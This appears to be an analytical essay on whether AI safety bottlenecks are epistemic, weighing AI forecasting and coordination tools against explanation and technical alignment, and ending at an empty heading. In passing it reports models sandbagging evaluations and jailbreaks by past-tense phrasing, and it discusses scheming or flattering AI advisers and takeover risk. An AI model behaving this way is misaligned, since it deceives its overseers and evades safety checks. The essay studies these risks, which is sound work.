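# Which AI safety bottlenecks are epistemic, and whether epistemic tools deserve priority

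## What makes a bottleneck in AI safety epistemic

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. The gravest harm it considers is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of humanity. People in the field disagree about where extra money and effort would do most to prevent it. Some want to build AI tools that help people find out what is true about AI and agree on it. Critics reply that ignorance is a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of technical alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and checking that they do), the incentives that push companies and countries to race, or the absence of anyone with the power to enforce a rule. Judging between these views requires knowing which of the obstacles better information could remove.

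### What has to go right

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) models each AI developer as having a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely). Development becomes dangerous when the frontier moves outside the range. Carlsmith names three factors that keep it inside. Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control over an AI system's motivations or tighter limits on what a misbehaving system could do. Risk evaluation tracks the frontier and the range and forecasts how the next step in development will change them, using tools such as tests for dangerous capabilities and structured arguments that a system is safe. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or stop development when safety requires it, and it can come from one company's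 caution, mutual commitments, or government enforcement.

Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave where toxic slime covers some surfaces and releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear. These factors can partly replace one another. Explorers who see the slime and stay put will survive without a lamp, though they get no further. Carlsmith calls the AI equivalent "costly non-failure", in which humanity keeps control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligent AI. A flashlight alone doesn't protect explorers who keep walking. One careful developer isn't enough either, because another may be careless, and each may fear that the other will gain power or market share.

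Carlsmith adds a catch-all category, backdrop capacity, which covers a society's wealth, health and institutions, and the general quality of its discussion and forecasting. Tools for better reasoning could strengthen this capacity as well as risk evaluation. But in his next essay, *AI for AI safety*, he doubts that safety work should aim at backdrop capacity, because its influence on the risk is diffuse. The case for such tools is therefore easier to assess when advocates can name a decision the tools would improve.

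### A test for epistemic bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the factor that currently limits progress towards safe AI, so that improving other factors helps little. Carlsmith uses the word this way when he says that, if the world can already pause AI development and mainly lacks the political will, it is unclear how much AI labour alone would help. A bottleneck is epistemic if it would ease when the people concerned had more accurate beliefs, even if their goals, incentives and powers stayed the same.

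We can test whether a bottleneck meets that definition by imagining correcting an actor's beliefs about a decision without changing the actor's goals, incentives or abilities. If the actor would then decide differently, the bottleneck is at least partly epistemic.

A company leader who is about to release a model may wrongly think it is safe. The mistake is easy to make. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current evaluation methods are unreliable for measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. If the leader wants to avoid a disaster and is able to delay the release, the bottleneck is epistemic, because showing them the true state of the model would be enough to make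 them delay.

The verdict assumes that decision makers who see an unsolved safety problem will hold back development or deployment (the halt assumption). It also assumes that the problem is legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Where both conditions hold, a catastrophe would be an unforced error, meaning one that almost no powerful person wanted and that better-informed people would have avoided. Claiming that most takeover risk comes from unforced errors is in effect claiming that cases like this one are typical.

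A second leader knows that the model is unsafe but fears a rival. Carlsmith gives a numerical example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay that he wrote as an Anthropic employee speaking for himself. A country's leaders think that the chance of human extinction is 50% if they build superintelligence first and 60% if a rival does. If they expect the rival to rush, they have a strong reason to rush too, because the risk is lower and they prefer a world under their own leadership to one under the rival's. Telling them again that their system is dangerous would not change that. If they are right about the rival, they have no relevant false belief to correct, and the bottleneck is their incentives. If the rival would in fact hold back, a false belief is driving the race, and the bottleneck is epistemic. Models of races differ largely in how often each version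 occurs.

The last case is a regulator who knows that a company has broken a safety rule but has no power to punish it. The regulator's beliefs are already true, so by this test the bottleneck is not epistemic. But the answer can change if we consider a different actor. Legislators may not know about the breach, and might grant the missing power if they did. Carlsmith counts protests, boycotts, divestment and public wariness among the things that restrain developers, and all of these depend on what people outside the company believe. Some of an executive's incentives therefore come from other people's opinions. So calling a bottleneck epistemic or not means little without specifying whose beliefs and which decision are involved.

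### When true information is worth nothing

Decision theory measures the value of a piece of information as the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites definitions by Schlaifer from 1959 and Howard from 1967, who measured this value as the most one should pay for the information.

 

According to *The Value of Information and Control* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, information never has negative value for a single decision maker, who can always ignore it. Its value is zero if the best action is the same whatever the information turns out to be.

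For example, suppose a leader must decide whether to launch a model. To the leader, a launch that goes well is worth 10 units, a disaster is worth −100, and holding back is worth 0. If the leader puts the probability of disaster at 5%, launching has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the leader launches. The leader would hold back only if they put the probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

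If the leader can run a free, infallible test before the launch, it clears the model 95 times in 100 and the launch earns 10. The other five times, the leader holds back and gets 0. The expected value rises to 9.5, so the test is worth 5. A more realistic test might flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. After a warning from this test, the probability of disaster is about 30%, far above the threshold, so the leader holds back. This test is worth about 3. A warning from a poor test that flags 30% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones raises the probability only to about 6%, still below the threshold. The leader launches whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing even though it provides some evidence about the model.

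An infallible test can be worthless too. Suppose that a rival will launch whatever the leader does, that the rival's model is dangerous whenever the leader's is, and that losing the race is a setback of 5 units. If the leader's model is dangerous, launching loses 100 units and holding back loses 105, because the rival's launch causes the disaster anyway. If the model is safe, launching gains 10 and holding back loses 5. Launching is better in both cases, so no test result can change the choice.

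| Test before launch | Chance of disaster after a warning | Choice after a warning | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible | 100% | Hold back | 5 |
| Flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones | about 30% | Hold back | about 3 |
| Flags 30% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones | about 6% | Launch | 0 |
| Infallible, but a rival launches regardless | 100% | Launch | 0 |

The regulator without powers is in a simpler position still, with only one course open and so no choice for a finding to reverse.

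All these figures are the leader's own. If the leader put the harm from a disaster at 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and the leader would not launch at 5%. Better information could move the leader from 100 to 1,000 if the 100 came from a mistaken picture of what the disaster would involve. It might not if the 100 reflects how little the leader cares about the people the disaster would hurt.

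Something similar happens inside ordinary firms. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one evaluation programme for deployed AI agents, starts from the premise that an evaluation is valuable only if it leads to a repair that would not have happened without it. Over five months, the programme produced findings every two weeks, while the production system changed three times. This suggests that the capacity to make repairs was scarcer than information, though the study notes that bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

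### One person's knowledge and everyone's

The arithmetic above concerns one decision maker. When several people have to act together, each may know the relevant fact and still be unable to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines a fact as mutual knowledge in a group if each member knows it, and as common knowledge if, in addition, each knows that each knows it, each knows that each knows that each knows it, and so on.

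The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a picnic. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and nobody can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Each messy diner can see the other, so everyone already knows that someone is messy. Neither diner moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if the other had been the only messy one, she would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Each concludes that she must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. The announcement changed what they did because it made a known fact common knowledge.

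Two leaders in a race can be in the same position as the diners before the bell. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 10% if neither country rushes and 50% if only one does. A leader who expects the other side to hold back may well prefer to hold back too, but one who expects the other side to rush will also rush. Both leaders could privately want to slow down while wrongly believing that the other does not. This bottleneck passes the test for being epistemic because the leaders lack true beliefs about each other.

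Public declarations are one remedy. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Its preamble says the statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement could show each of them that the others professed concern, but not what any of them would do about it, because it commits none of them to slowing down. Philosophers also doubt that people ever reach common knowledge in the strict sense, in which everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, and have developed weaker notions for real cases.

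People can fail to cooperate even with full common knowledge. The encyclopedia retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times, and who would both do better if each helped with the other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour will have nothing to gain by helping her once she has helped him, so she doesn't help, and both crops suffer. They fail to cooperate because neither can make a promise that the other has reason to believe, even though neither is mistaken about anything.

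### Epistemic tools and coordination tools

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, distinguishes epistemic tools from coordination tools in its profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true or likely, such as fact-checkers and forecasters. An AI fact-checker might assess claims more reliably and impartially than people do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest that an AI forecaster with a strong record could align the expectations of opposing parties. Carlsmith points out that forecasting also gives concrete, quantitative feedback, which helps both in training a system and in judging how good it is.

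A coordination tool is an AI system that helps parties reach or keep agreements. A negotiation aid could search a very large number of possible deals, or handle each side's confidential information without revealing it to the other. A verification system could monitor whether parties are keeping an agreement, perhaps as an inspector that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put automated alignment research in a third group, tools that address one specific risk directly.

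80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that when leaders go to war despite having a less damaging settlement available, it is often because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. Epistemic tools mainly address the trouble with sharing information, while coordination tools address both.

Verification is hard to classify because it produces only information but can also change incentives. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe situations in which every decision maker would accept an agreement if they could trust the rest to follow it. If the others would in fact comply, verification corrects a false suspicion and so works as an epistemic tool. If they would cheat whenever nobody was looking, the suspicion is correct, and verification helps by deterring cheating, provided that someone is able and willing to respond to what it detects.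 The bottleneck in this second situation is not epistemic, because deterrence changes incentives, which the test holds fixed.

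## The view that AI tools for better reasoning deserve priority

### Unforced errors

Lukas Finnveden set out this view in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He uses "AI for epistemics" to mean work on AI that helps a society find facts, make forecasts and decide what to believe.

Finnveden expects AI eventually to do most of this work. He thinks people will hand it over readily because copying software costs almost nothing and because developers may learn to train systems that reliably seek the truth. AI also makes reasoning easier to study. Unlike with a human analyst, an experimenter can control exactly what an AI system has seen and repeat the same question to learn which ways of thinking lead to right answers.

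Finnveden thinks better reasoning could help prevent catastrophe because the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate how likely it is. He writes that his probability of AI takeover would "more than halve" if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (A person is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) He also thinks that almost nobody powerful wants human extinction, and he strongly suspects that the majority could stop the exceptions from causing it.

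The halving is Finnveden's personal judgement. He does not give the probability he starts from, or any model or data to support the change. The judgement makes sense only if the risk really is high, since people with accurate beliefs about a small risk would have little reason to act. It also depends on the halt assumption and on leaders having the power to stop.

Finnveden accepts that some AI races could continue even if the competitors had accurate beliefs. In a footnote he describes competitors for whom losing is worse than winning by about as much as an AI takeover is worse than losing. If no important player underestimated the risk, he would expect such races only between countries, because a government that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop the race among its own companies. He is "decently optimistic" that countries would stop too if all of them put the probability of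 takeover at 20% or more.

Carlsmith's two countries are a problem for that optimism, because their leaders may rush even at a risk of 50% or more. Finnveden partly answers this in his remarks on brinkmanship. He suspects that countries could find a better way if it were common knowledge that the dangerous course would probably end in doom. They would need more than accurate beliefs about AI, since each country would also need some reason to expect the other to hold back.

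The estimate compares the world Finnveden expects with a world in which people already judge the risk well. It doesn't measure the effect of building tools, which would only make the second world somewhat more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of takeover is 24% if people's beliefs stay poor and 10% if they become well calibrated, and that the chance of good calibration is 20%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 10% = 21.2%, so learning that people will be well calibrated would more than halve it. Now suppose that better tools raise the chance of good calibration from 20% to 30%. The overall probability falls to 19.8%, a cut of 1.4 percentage points, or about 7% of the risk. That could still be an excellent return on the money. But even 7% may be too high on these numbers, because a world in which people judge AI risk well probably has other advantages,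 such as steadier governments or clearer warning signs, that the tools would not supply.

### Why early choices might last

High stakes alone don't show that anyone should work on the problem now, because early effort changes little if AI systems will end up giving good advice anyway and people will come to trust it. Finnveden therefore argues that the outcome may be path-dependent, meaning that early choices could decide which of several lasting states a society ends up in. He considers his arguments for path dependence less solid than his arguments about importance.

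He first argues that people today know less than the available technology would allow, partly because political and self-serving motives distort what they believe, and that better AI will not automatically remove those motives. Poor reasoning methods also tend to perpetuate themselves. Many people choose the truth when the choice is clear, but someone with poor methods can't easily tell which new method would be better, and that uncertainty lets them keep believing what they prefer.

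Finnveden also appeals to a veil of ignorance, a term from political philosophy for choosing rules before knowing how they will affect you. People may support a powerful new way of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their views, then oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. If he is right, the best time to get rival parties to accept an AI forecaster is before it makes a forecast that either of them dislikes. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who distrusts an older method and so distrusts a new one that resembles it, however good the new one looks on its merits.

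His argument about early investment is more tentative. He can imagine AI companies working continuously to make their systems strong forecasters and strategic analysts, and sharing those abilities with other institutions. He can just as easily imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research, though he admits that this may only reflect his own ignorance. He thinks any neglect would be temporary, because sufficiently capable systems could easily turn to strategic questions. The delay would do harm if leaders had to make their most important decisions before that help arrived. He also wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to receive powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

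Forethought returned to feedback loops in 2026 in *The good, the bad and the ugly*. The good is a set of tools that would let anyone see a speaker's track record, trace a claim to its origin, or get a skilled forecast on demand. The bad is unintended harm. For instance, technology may change the world faster than people can follow, AI may fill hard-to-check subjects with plausible errors, or people may keep trusting a mediocre early tool after better ones appear. The ugly is deliberate harm, including automated propaganda, surveillance that makes people afraid to think aloud, and campaigns to discredit the institutions that help the public understand events.

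Forethought argues that early improvement or decline in reasoning could compound. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so both errors and accurate statements carry over. Early systems also shape what users expect, which affects what companies can sell. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as precedents for improvement, and cults that press members to cut off doubting relatives as a precedent for decline. These cases show that both kinds of loop exist, but they are little evidence of how often societies get stuck, since Forethought picked them as illustrations. The Scientific Revolution even counts against the argument, because the societies that went through it started with poor methods and escaped them.

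However, societies have usually corrected themselves to some extent. Deceiving a population has taken many willing helpers, and gross deception provokes opposition. People have also learned to adapt to each new medium. Forethought replies that AI could weaken both corrections, because automated labour can replace the helpers and AI changes the environment much faster than people can adapt. It thinks it "decently likely" that people's grasp of the world will become much better or much worse than it has ever been, but concedes in a footnote that the effect may be stronger for the worse. People could withdraw into closed AI-filtered bubbles before any regulator reacted. The gains from tracing the origin of claims depend instead on origins being hard to fake.

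Forethought leaves open whose beliefs matter most. Good outcomes might depend on improving everyone's understanding, or the judgement of the people who already think most clearly. The answer makes a large practical difference for takeover risk. Finnveden says he especially cares about the decisions of frontier AI companies and governments. A fact-checker for the general public would affect those decisions only as far as the public can influence them.

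### What AI should become relatively better at

Finnveden divides the practical work into two kinds. The first would raise AI's epistemic abilities faster than its other abilities, and includes measuring those abilities well. The second would help true findings from AI spread, and help people trust AI as much as it deserves. He writes mostly about the first kind, but says this is an accident of how the essay came about and that he does not consider the second less important.

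Finnveden wants AI to be better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. An AI that is persuasive mainly when it is right moves people towards the truth on average, while one that can persuade anyone of anything helps whoever controls it. He cites a published test, "web of lies", in which models seemed significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods. He wondered whether honesty training had simply made the models bad at lying, but Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, said that as far as he knew the team had no trouble getting the model to lie. The result is encouraging, but it concerns models from 2024 or earlier and doesn't settle how far the advantage will last as models become more persuasive.

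Finnveden also wants AI to be more useful for understanding the world than for building new technology. Understanding here covers forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building covers coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, without being confident, that progress in understanding lowers the danger from new technology. For the distinction to be of any use, developers must be able to advance one without advancing the other equally. He gives four reasons to think that they can:

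- Builders usually get quick feedback about whether something works.
- Precise mathematical models are easier to make, and more useful, in building.
- Technical problems divide more neatly into specialised parts, while understanding often means combining messy evidence from many fields.
- Questions about the world are more political, so people working on them have to correct for bias more often.

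The first of these is also a reason for pessimism. AI training works best where a computer can easily check answers. One critic of Forethought's 2026 essay argues that AI is therefore already improving quickly in mathematics and coding, but very slowly in philosophy and long-range strategy. If so, the default trend is the reverse of the one Finnveden wants, which makes the work more valuable if it can succeed, but also harder to do.

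His last comparison concerns knowledge that AI systems have but their developers can't use. An AI trained to predict share prices might develop subtle theories about the world, but its developers would see only its price predictions. If AI systems could use such knowledge for their own ends and people could not, AI takeover would become more likely. Finnveden therefore supports research on three related problems. Scalable oversight uses AI to help human supervisors judge systems more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong generalisation research studies how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report what it knows on matters where nobody can directly reward honesty. All three are also alignment research, so people who prioritise technical alignment and people who prioritise epistemic tools could both fund this work.

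Forecasting is his main example of an ability to develop directly. For events a day ahead, he suggests that some AI systems could write questions about tomorrow's news, others could answer them, and others could mark the answers after reading the next day's paper. This would produce enough data for a model to acquire instincts that it can't put into words. For events between one month and a year ahead, there is too little data for that, but developers could compare different styles of reasoning and teach models the ones that do best. Results for events more than a year ahead would come too late to learn from, so people would have to judge the reasoning, using what the one-month to one-year forecasts had taught them about which kinds of argument tend to hold up.

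Finnveden also proposes that testers make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people who rely on its advice notice. If they don't, he says, we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead us about the long-range future too.

Another way to get long-range data is past-casting, which means training a model only on old text and having it predict events that have since happened. The practical obstacle is dating the text, because a news article updated later can reveal the answer. One research team got round this by letting its system read only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web.

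The second kind of work concerns institutions more than software. Finnveden would like independent evaluators to report how often an AI's statements are clearly false and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. They could also test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with the AI. He suggests a law against paying developers to make their AI favour the payer. Under such a law, a shop could run its own promotional chatbot but could not pay the developer of a general-purpose assistant to have it recommend the shop. He is wary of laws against AI falsehoods. He thinks such laws could be good if courts applied them narrowly, but very bad if governments used them to push a political agenda.

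He would also like a non-partisan public agency to use AI to inform government decisions, or to check whether other agencies' AI is truth-seeking. His model is the US Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to rely less on estimates from the president's staff. In one survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. He admits that his impression rests on that survey and a Wikipedia article. The office is still a useful precedent for people accepting numbers from a body neither side controls, but it doesn't show whether they would accept numbers from an AI.

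### The order in which capabilities arrive

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt respond to the objection that companies will build useful tools anyway. They accept that extra effort may bring a popular application forward by only a few weeks or months, but argue that this can be enough to matter. When AI is improving quickly, a tool that keeps pace with the frontier can be far more capable than one that lags a few months behind. A small change in timing can also reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive. For example, techniques for controlling AI systems might keep up if AI can automate safety research before it can automate research on making AI more powerful, but they may fall behind if the order is reversed.

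The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose companies will have to decide in 20 months whether to let AI systems run AI research, and an AI forecaster with a convincing track record would otherwise be ready in 22. Speeding up its development by three months would make it available in time for that decision. If it would otherwise be ready in 30 months, the same speedup would not help with that decision. The argument is therefore strongest when the two dates are close, and nobody knows how close they are. Finnveden similarly wrote in an earlier essay, *Project ideas*, that AI might well solve these problems later, but that it is unclear whether this help will come before or after the capabilities that cause the problems.

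A tool also needs to arrive early enough for other people to build on it. If an AI forecaster becomes accurate a week before a decision, a government will have no track record to examine and no staff who know how to use the forecaster.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways to speed up a chosen application:

- Developers can collect specialised data, such as examples of mistakes in decision-making, or write benchmarks that give other developers a target.
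- They can build software around an existing model that makes it better at one task. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it could still pay off if the improvement falls in a critical period.
- Advocates can persuade company leaders and governments to reserve computing power for the application, which will matter more as AI does more of the research.
- They can also remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, for example by designing a better interface or building a brand that people trust.

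A small group can usually build a helpful AI application without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one often requires agreement among rivals. This is a large part of the proposal's appeal, and one of the reasons Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give for moving perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk into the area now. The advantage applies more to building tools than to getting them used. No developer can make a chief executive consult a forecasting tool, or make two governments accept the same one, so use still depends on the people whose decisions the tool is supposed to improve.

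Automation may make that last step a larger share of the problem. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought predicts that as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to devote enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. If so, prototypes made today will matter less than the data, reputations and promises of computing power that people secure now.

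Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also acknowledge dangers in the tools they favour, chiefly in coordination tools. A small group could use them to gain and keep power over everyone else. Tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them.

### AI advisers that counsel restraint

The most ambitious version of the case is that AI itself could help the world avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace, possibly faster than people can supervise. One advocate, writing in 2026, hopes that powerful AI advisers could help by analysing policy for decision makers across society, running simulations, and mapping the likely results of each option. If an uncontrolled explosion were likely, competent and honest advisers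 would notice and advise against it, and people who had learned to trust them could coordinate around that advice. A related suggestion is that AI systems might have their own reasons to object, since each generation of models would be building its replacement without knowing whether the replacement would share its goals.

The advocate presents this as a sketch and names three ways it could fail. Developers have an incentive to train away any worries their models express about AI development, even though those worries are the advice most worth hearing. A model might also tell users what they want to hear. The advocate compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health more than the patient's wishes and also has duties to the public. Finally, different models might give different advice to people with different appetites for risk, leading some groups to slow down while others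 raced ahead. Groups that would have been willing to hold back together would then each have reason to rush.

To guard against fragmentation, the advocate proposes a common body of knowledge for models to reason from and shared institutions for settling disagreements, such as new forms of scientific review or structured debate between systems. These institutions may be easier to steer than the inner workings of a single model, because people can inspect the exchanges between systems. Tests of models' intellectual honesty would help users choose which models to take advice from.

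The plan assumes systems that are powerful but not superhuman, and at least partly aligned. Some alignment work therefore has to come before the advice, because a system with hidden goals could recommend caution or speed to serve those goals. The plan also relies on the halt assumption. An AI adviser might add to human experts' warnings a long public record of being right on other questions, which is one reason Finnveden wants such records to start early.

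A critic also argued that today's AI learns inefficiently and makes up for it with enormous amounts of data, but there is little data on strategy. Giving AI good strategic judgement might therefore require it to learn as efficiently as people do, which would speed up AI progress in general. The advocate largely accepted this and proposed changing how developers train models, investing heavily in data about good reasoning on vague questions, or building elaborate supporting systems around models that still reason unevenly.

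### Who pays for the work

The Future of Life Foundation is the funder most closely associated with the idea. From July to October 2025 it ran the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a 12-week programme that offered researchers and builders a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 each and an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its announcement, the foundation said that AI tools for better reasoning "could be decisive in averting existential risk". It said it feared that leaders would misunderstand a fast-changing situation or fail to coordinate. Fellows were to build prototypes and present them to possible funders, and the foundation offered to help some of them start organisations. It also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the paper with Vaintrob, so the case for the field comes partly from people its main backer pays.

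In 2026 the foundation set aside about $200,000 for a competition to find AI-assisted methods of investigating disputed questions, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and entries due on 19 July. The *epistemic case study* questions were the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. The COVID-19 question shows why the foundation thinks such methods are needed. In a judged debate in 2024, two well-prepared people argued for 15 hours and reached opposite conclusions, and six statistical analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude.

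FLF believes the best human investigations are rare mainly because they take diligence and time, which AI can supply. It wants the results to be structured records that other people can check and extend, whereas existing research assistants mostly produce reports for a single user. It also expects to use the tools itself, and says good ones could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year.

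Smaller grants have gone to related work. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) includes $50,000 for David Rozado to study political bias in language models, including whether a model judges a study's methods by the same standard when the results favour different political views. The stated worry is that people may one day ask AI for original economic analysis and be unable to tell whether it is biased. In its *Request for Proposals* for automated research and forecasting, the Foresight Institute makes a version of the path-dependence argument, that early choices may set the norms for how people use AI to produce knowledge.

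Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made a much larger commitment in December 2025, when it announced a call for projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. In the *Request for Proposals*, it planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, with a typical grant of $100,000 to $1 million. It expected AI companies to fix blatant errors such as invented court cases, because those hurt sales, but thought charitable money could do more about subtler biases, which might not hurt sales at all. It was mainly interested in high-stakes decisions, especially about global catastrophic risks, though it expected only a minority of projects to deal with those risks directly.

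Coefficient Giving also considered whether such grants might speed up general AI progress by producing training data or benchmarks for developers to aim for. It judged the net effect more likely to be good, because the sums were modest and the grants focused on particular uses of existing models. This defence weakens if the field grows as large as its advocates want.

The call closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which ran the call, and would probably support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund stopped operating on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for navigating transformative AI. The fund made $15.9 million in grants in 2025, according to an outside tally. It also paid for tournaments and research on forecasting methods, so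 its closure is weak evidence about what the funder now thinks of AI tools.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. The planned spending on AI for reasoning was about 5% or 6% of that. Coefficient Giving's newer call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, invites them to build for AI what other dangerous industries already have, such as certification authorities, incident investigators and independent auditors. Much of the work of these bodies is finding things out, so a founder of epistemic tools might fit the call, but the examples are all institutions with a formal role in an industry.

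EA Funds has made a similar choice. It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund whose main focus is technical safety and governance, with forecasting among the supporting fields.

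## The view that plain explanation matters more than tools

Some people agree that the bottleneck is epistemic but doubt that AI tools are the remedy. They think that if company leaders and lawmakers don't know about a danger, someone can explain it to them. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, gave a theoretical reason for putting explanation first. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion on practical grounds and began briefing lawmakers one at a time.

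### How solving one problem can expose another

Dai starts from the halt assumption. If it holds, solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment happens sooner. That leaves less time for the illegible problems, which don't stop leaders from deploying. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more powerful.

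Suppose that researchers need six years to solve a legible problem and ten to solve an illegible one. Leaders who see only the legible problem will deploy after six years, four years too early. If extra staff solve the legible problem in four years, leaders will deploy six years too early. If someone instead makes the illegible problem clear to leaders, they will wait the full ten years, until researchers have solved both.

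This is why Dai thinks making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. He even ranks explaining such a problem above working on it directly, because developers are unlikely to implement a solution to a problem they don't recognise. Explanation can also attract researchers and funders, who tend to overlook the same problems as leaders. He says the argument began with his unease when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had long wanted more philosophers in the field, and realised he wanted them to work on the illegible problems.

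One example in his follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), is "Morality is scary". Dai thinks that human morality often comes from status games, in which people compete for standing in their group, and that these games can amplify arbitrary parts of our values with frightening results. Suppose a company builds a powerful AI that follows instructions and lets its overseers correct it, and releases it after solving every problem its leaders know about. The people in charge then use it to impose moral views that they hold largely because those views won them admiration. The system worked as designed, so testing its obedience would not have revealed the problem. If the leaders had understood it, they would have had a reason to decide who should direct the system, and how, before releasing it.

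A commenter on Dai's essay thought such philosophical questions could wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction. Dai pointed him to the morality problem, and the commenter conceded that even if philosophers gave the AI the right answers, the public could press its overseers to replace them with wrong ones. He suggested letting a group of talented philosophers work isolated from public pressure. Another commenter replied that this only moves the problem, since everyone would then have to worry about the values of whoever controlled the AI.

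### Where the argument is weakest

The argument applies only to safety work that would otherwise have delayed a release. One commenter on the essay considered Carlsmith's move, which the commenter took to mean work on Anthropic's model spec, a description of how the company's models should behave. The commenter argued that Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down over a poor spec, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec. Replying to a similar objection from someone else, Dai said his conclusion would then apply to whichever safety problems are likely to hold up deployment. His examples of problems that companies do insist on fixing include models that help terrorists on demand or say they want to exterminate humanity. Plenty of alignment research does not affect release dates, so Dai's argument is no reason to avoid it.

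Several commenters also doubt the halt assumption, and expect competitive pressure to push leaders ahead even when they can see the danger. If these commenters are right, solving legible problems shortens the available time only slightly, but explaining illegible ones also gains little.

Another reply, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that legible problems may be prerequisites for the illegible ones. Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains models towards answers that people rate highly. On this argument, aligning today's models may build the knowledge and skill that researchers will need to align far more capable ones. Dai questions how strong that dependency is, and asks whether some less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter is also suspicious of RLHF,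 but for a different reason. He thinks progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, which would do harm even if it never changed a release date.

Legibility also comes in degrees, as Dai acknowledges, and it depends on the audience. Working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to help others understand it, since a demonstration in a real model can persuade people who aren't persuaded by an abstract argument. One commenter suspects that the best time to work on a danger is just after it becomes visible in experiments, because researchers can then test their solutions. Another points out that many alignment researchers already believe they work on problems that executives and politicians can't see. These researchers may agree with Dai's principle but disagree about which problems are still illegible.

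The most practical worry is that the argument could lead scarce researchers towards questions that don't matter. A commenter described a possible world in which the legible problems are mostly the important ones and leaders don't halt for them anyway. He didn't claim that we live in that world, but he wanted concrete examples before ruling it out. Dai had avoided giving any because people tend to dismiss an illegible problem when they first hear of it. That may be true, but people also dismiss problems that really are unimportant, so we can't tell from a poor reception whether a problem matters. One reader said the essay had already made him care slightly less about AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, which he had been studying the month before.

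### Back towards tools

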